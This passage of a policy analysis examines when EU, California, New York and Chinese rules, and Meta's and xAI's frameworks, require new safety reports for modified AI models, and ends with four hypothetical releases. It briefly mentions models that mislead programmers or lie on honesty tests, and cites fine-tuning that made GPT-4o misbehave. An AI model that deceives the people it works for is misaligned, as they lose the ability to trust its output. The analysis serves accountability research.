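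Whether a company signed has been a poor guide to what it publishes. Meta refused to sign and then published the longest safety reports of the five. Mistral signed everything, yet the Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. Mistral may have sent the AI Office more than it published, or the model may not count as having systemic risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether it has since acted against a developer over a missing or outdated document. It is also unclear what effect its separate guidelines on modified models have, though they could determine whether a variant counts as a new model.

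### California's "substantially modified" models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A fine-tuned version of a frontier model is therefore also a frontier model, however little computing the fine-tuning used.

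A smaller model in the same family can easily fall outside the law if it is trained from scratch. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 30 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 5% of the threshold. The law would require nothing for that model, regardless of how many people used it.

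Distilled models are harder to classify. Training the small model may use little computation, but it learns from a teacher model whose training used a great deal. The definition doesn't specify whether the teacher's computation counts. Excluding it seems the more natural reading, since a teacher isn't a "preceding foundation model" that the developer has modified.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report.

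California's law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. This flexibility is useful because a fixed rule about computation would miss small fine-tunes with large effects. But two companies could make the same change and only one would need a new report. California reviews the law's definitions every year, according to National Law Review, so a common test could still emerge.

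A full report could still leave out most of the results that distinguish one variant from another. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, cyberattacks or other serious crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control. Flattery, bias and most lies fall outside that definition, so a developer could comply without saying how often its coding model misleads the programmer.

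The deadline is stricter than some developers' practice. SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.5 card six days after the model's launch, and Meta dated its first Muse Spark report 20 days after that model's launch. Neither gap proves a violation, because the companies haven't confirmed how much computation the models used, and a shorter page published at launch might have contained the required summaries. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, did summarise some conclusions.

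If Grok 4.7 is above the threshold and xAI published nothing about its risks at launch, the case would be more serious, because a larger base model is hard to describe as a minor modification. A search found no card for Grok 4.7, but xAI may have described the risks in another kind of document that the law accepts.

Betas are another unclear case. The law counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that a soft rollout is an evaluation. That argument is stronger when the model goes to a few invited testers than when it goes to ordinary users who don't know they have a new model.

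California's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a small amount for companies of this size, and the law may have more effect by making their own policies enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

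### Other laws and the promises made in Seoul

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum compared it with SB 53 while it was still a bill and described a narrower standard, in which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, but that comparison may not match the final law. New York's requirements for a modified version are unresolved, as are those of Illinois under its SB 315.

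China requires a security assessment before a public AI service launches, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. It is unclear whether a new size, mode or checkpoint needs a fresh filing, so DeepSeek and Alibaba might need one filing or many for a service whose model they update every few months.

Meta and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta tied its commitments to forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. On that reading, a small or fast version of a model would usually not be covered unless it matched the best models available at the time. No deadline or rule for updates is confirmed.

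### What Meta and xAI require of themselves

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the clearest test for variants of any confirmed company policy. Meta promises a report for a new Frontier AI model that it trains from scratch. An update also needs a report if it uses substantially more computation than the last version Meta reported on, crosses one of Meta's risk thresholds, or materially increases capabilities in the areas the framework covers. The last condition can cover new tools, agent software and input types.

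Meta measures the increase in computation against the last version that had a report, rather than the previous version, so small updates should eventually add up to an increase that requires a new report. But Meta doesn't say what percentage counts as "substantial", so outsiders can't tell when a new report is due.

For smaller changes, Meta presumes that the new version has the same risk level as the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This presumption is in tension with Meta's promise elsewhere in the framework to publish a report for "each closed or open Frontier AI release", because many of those releases could be minor updates.

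Meta published no report for Muse Spark 1.2, and whether one was needed depended largely on Meta's own judgement. The framework called for a report if the extra training on coding had materially improved the model's hacking skill. Otherwise, Meta could rely on version 1.1. Outsiders cannot tell which applies without the hacking results, which the report would have contained.

Meta makes firmer commitments about open models. It promises to update a report promptly when a change, such as moving from a closed deployment to an open release, alters the risk assessment. It also plans to test what an attacker could do by retraining an open-weight model. That should apply to Muse Spark Open and, if Meta considers it frontier AI, to the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

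Some of Meta's numerical limits would allow a variant to perform much worse. Meta would accept a model that refuses or safely answers 80% of harmful requests in the BioTIER test, and 40% under each attack in a typical set. The Contemplating mode refused 95.4%, so a later version could let through four times as many harmful requests and still meet the 80% minimum. Meta may set a higher minimum for riskier models.

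Meta's limit for hacking is stricter. If a model solves at least 75% of simple challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and withholds the planned release until it has run harder tests. The framework lists CyBench as one source of these challenges. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% on CyBench, which helps explain why Meta could no longer rule out high risk.

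xAI commits itself to much less. The framework from xAI (2026), effective on 30 June, promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations, and the release of an updated model is one of the occasions on which it may do so. It also describes evaluation as a precondition for public release, but doesn't promise to publish the results.

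The Code that xAI signed is stricter than xAI's own framework. It calls for a full assessment before a deliberate, material change reaches the market, even if the last yearly assessment was recent. The framework doesn't exempt xAI from this. xAI did more than its framework requires with the card for Grok 4.6, which it described as a modest update.

Neither of xAI's two latest frameworks explains when a modified model needs a new report under California's SB 53, although xAI claims to comply with the law in the one dated 30 December (xAI, 2025). With SpaceX's revenue counted, xAI almost certainly qualifies as a large developer, so its framework should explain this. xAI could argue that its general trigger points are enough, since the law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" the question. But those trigger points are optional and concern testing more than disclosure.

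xAI also seems to have dropped its numerical limits. In December, it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and lied on fewer than half the MASK questions. Neither number is in the June framework, which refers to risk tiers without listing them. Grok 4.6 would pass the old limit on lying easily, at least under the new grading.

(The June document doesn't state whether it replaces the December one. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, and whether xAI did so is unconfirmed.)

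We have not confirmed a comparable policy from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but we also have not searched specifically for either company's. Alibaba's governance page lists safety evaluation as a phase in the life of each model, and that phase might cover every variant.

### Four hypothetical releases

Suppose a developer has signed the EU safety chapter, is a large developer under SB 53 and has published a full assessment of an invented model, Heron Max. It now plans four releases. Heron Mini is a smaller model trained separately. Heron Code is Max with extra training on software. Heron Team runs several copies of Max together without changing its parameters. The March update replaces Max with a newer checkpoint under the same name. The last two columns show what would happen if the developer had adopted Meta's or xAI's policy.

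| Release | EU safety chapter | SB 53 | Meta's policy | xAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Mini | Unclear whether it is a version of Max or a separate model | No report if below 10²⁶ operations | New report if it counts as Frontier AI | Unclear for a small model |
| Heron Code | Updated report before release if the change is material | Report if "substantially modified" | New report if it meets one of the conditions | Optional smaller tests |
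| Heron Team | Updated report before release if the change is material | Unclear | New report if relevant capabilities rise materially | Optional smaller tests |
| March update | Updated report before release if the change is material | Report if "substantially modified" | New report if it meets one of the conditions | Optional smaller tests |

Heron Mini has the least certain position in the EU. The Code's examples of versions are models with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, which could all share one base, but Mini has its own parameters. The safety chapter doesn't apply to Mini if it counts as a separate model and isn't advanced enough to have systemic risk. If it counts as a version of Max and people use it widely, it belongs in Max's report. Treating Mini as a version is better for users, because the cheap model may handle most requests.

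Heron Code shows why the trigger shouldn't depend on computation alone. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples, which a developer that looked only at the amount of computation would call a minor modification. Meta's conditions for a new report focus on capabilities, so they would cover a rise in hacking skill but might not cover a coding model that had only become less honest. The EU Code explicitly includes propensities.

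The Code is fairly clear for Heron Team because it mentions both additional tools and extra computation at the time of use. Meta's policy mentions agent software, and Meta wrote a separate report for its Contemplating mode.

SB 53 is much harder to apply to Heron Team. The law defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the software that coordinates the copies. But it defines a frontier model by its training, and Heron Team has had no new training. A developer could reasonably argue that it has deployed the same model in a new product. A critic could reply that the law aims to inform the public about catastrophic risk, which a group of agents could increase without any change to the parameters.

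Keeping the old name doesn't exempt the March update from any of these rules. But SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with. If the developer makes ten small updates in a year, each might not be a substantial change from the previous one, while the tenth differs greatly from the model in the last report. The EU Code handles this better, because its test is whether the justification in the existing report still holds.

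The developer might instead keep the same checkpoint and change only Max's system prompt, as xAI did days after launching Grok 4. The EU report must include the system prompt, and the developer would have to update the report if a new prompt materially changed the model's propensities. It is unclear whether a new prompt can make a model "substantially modified" under SB 53.
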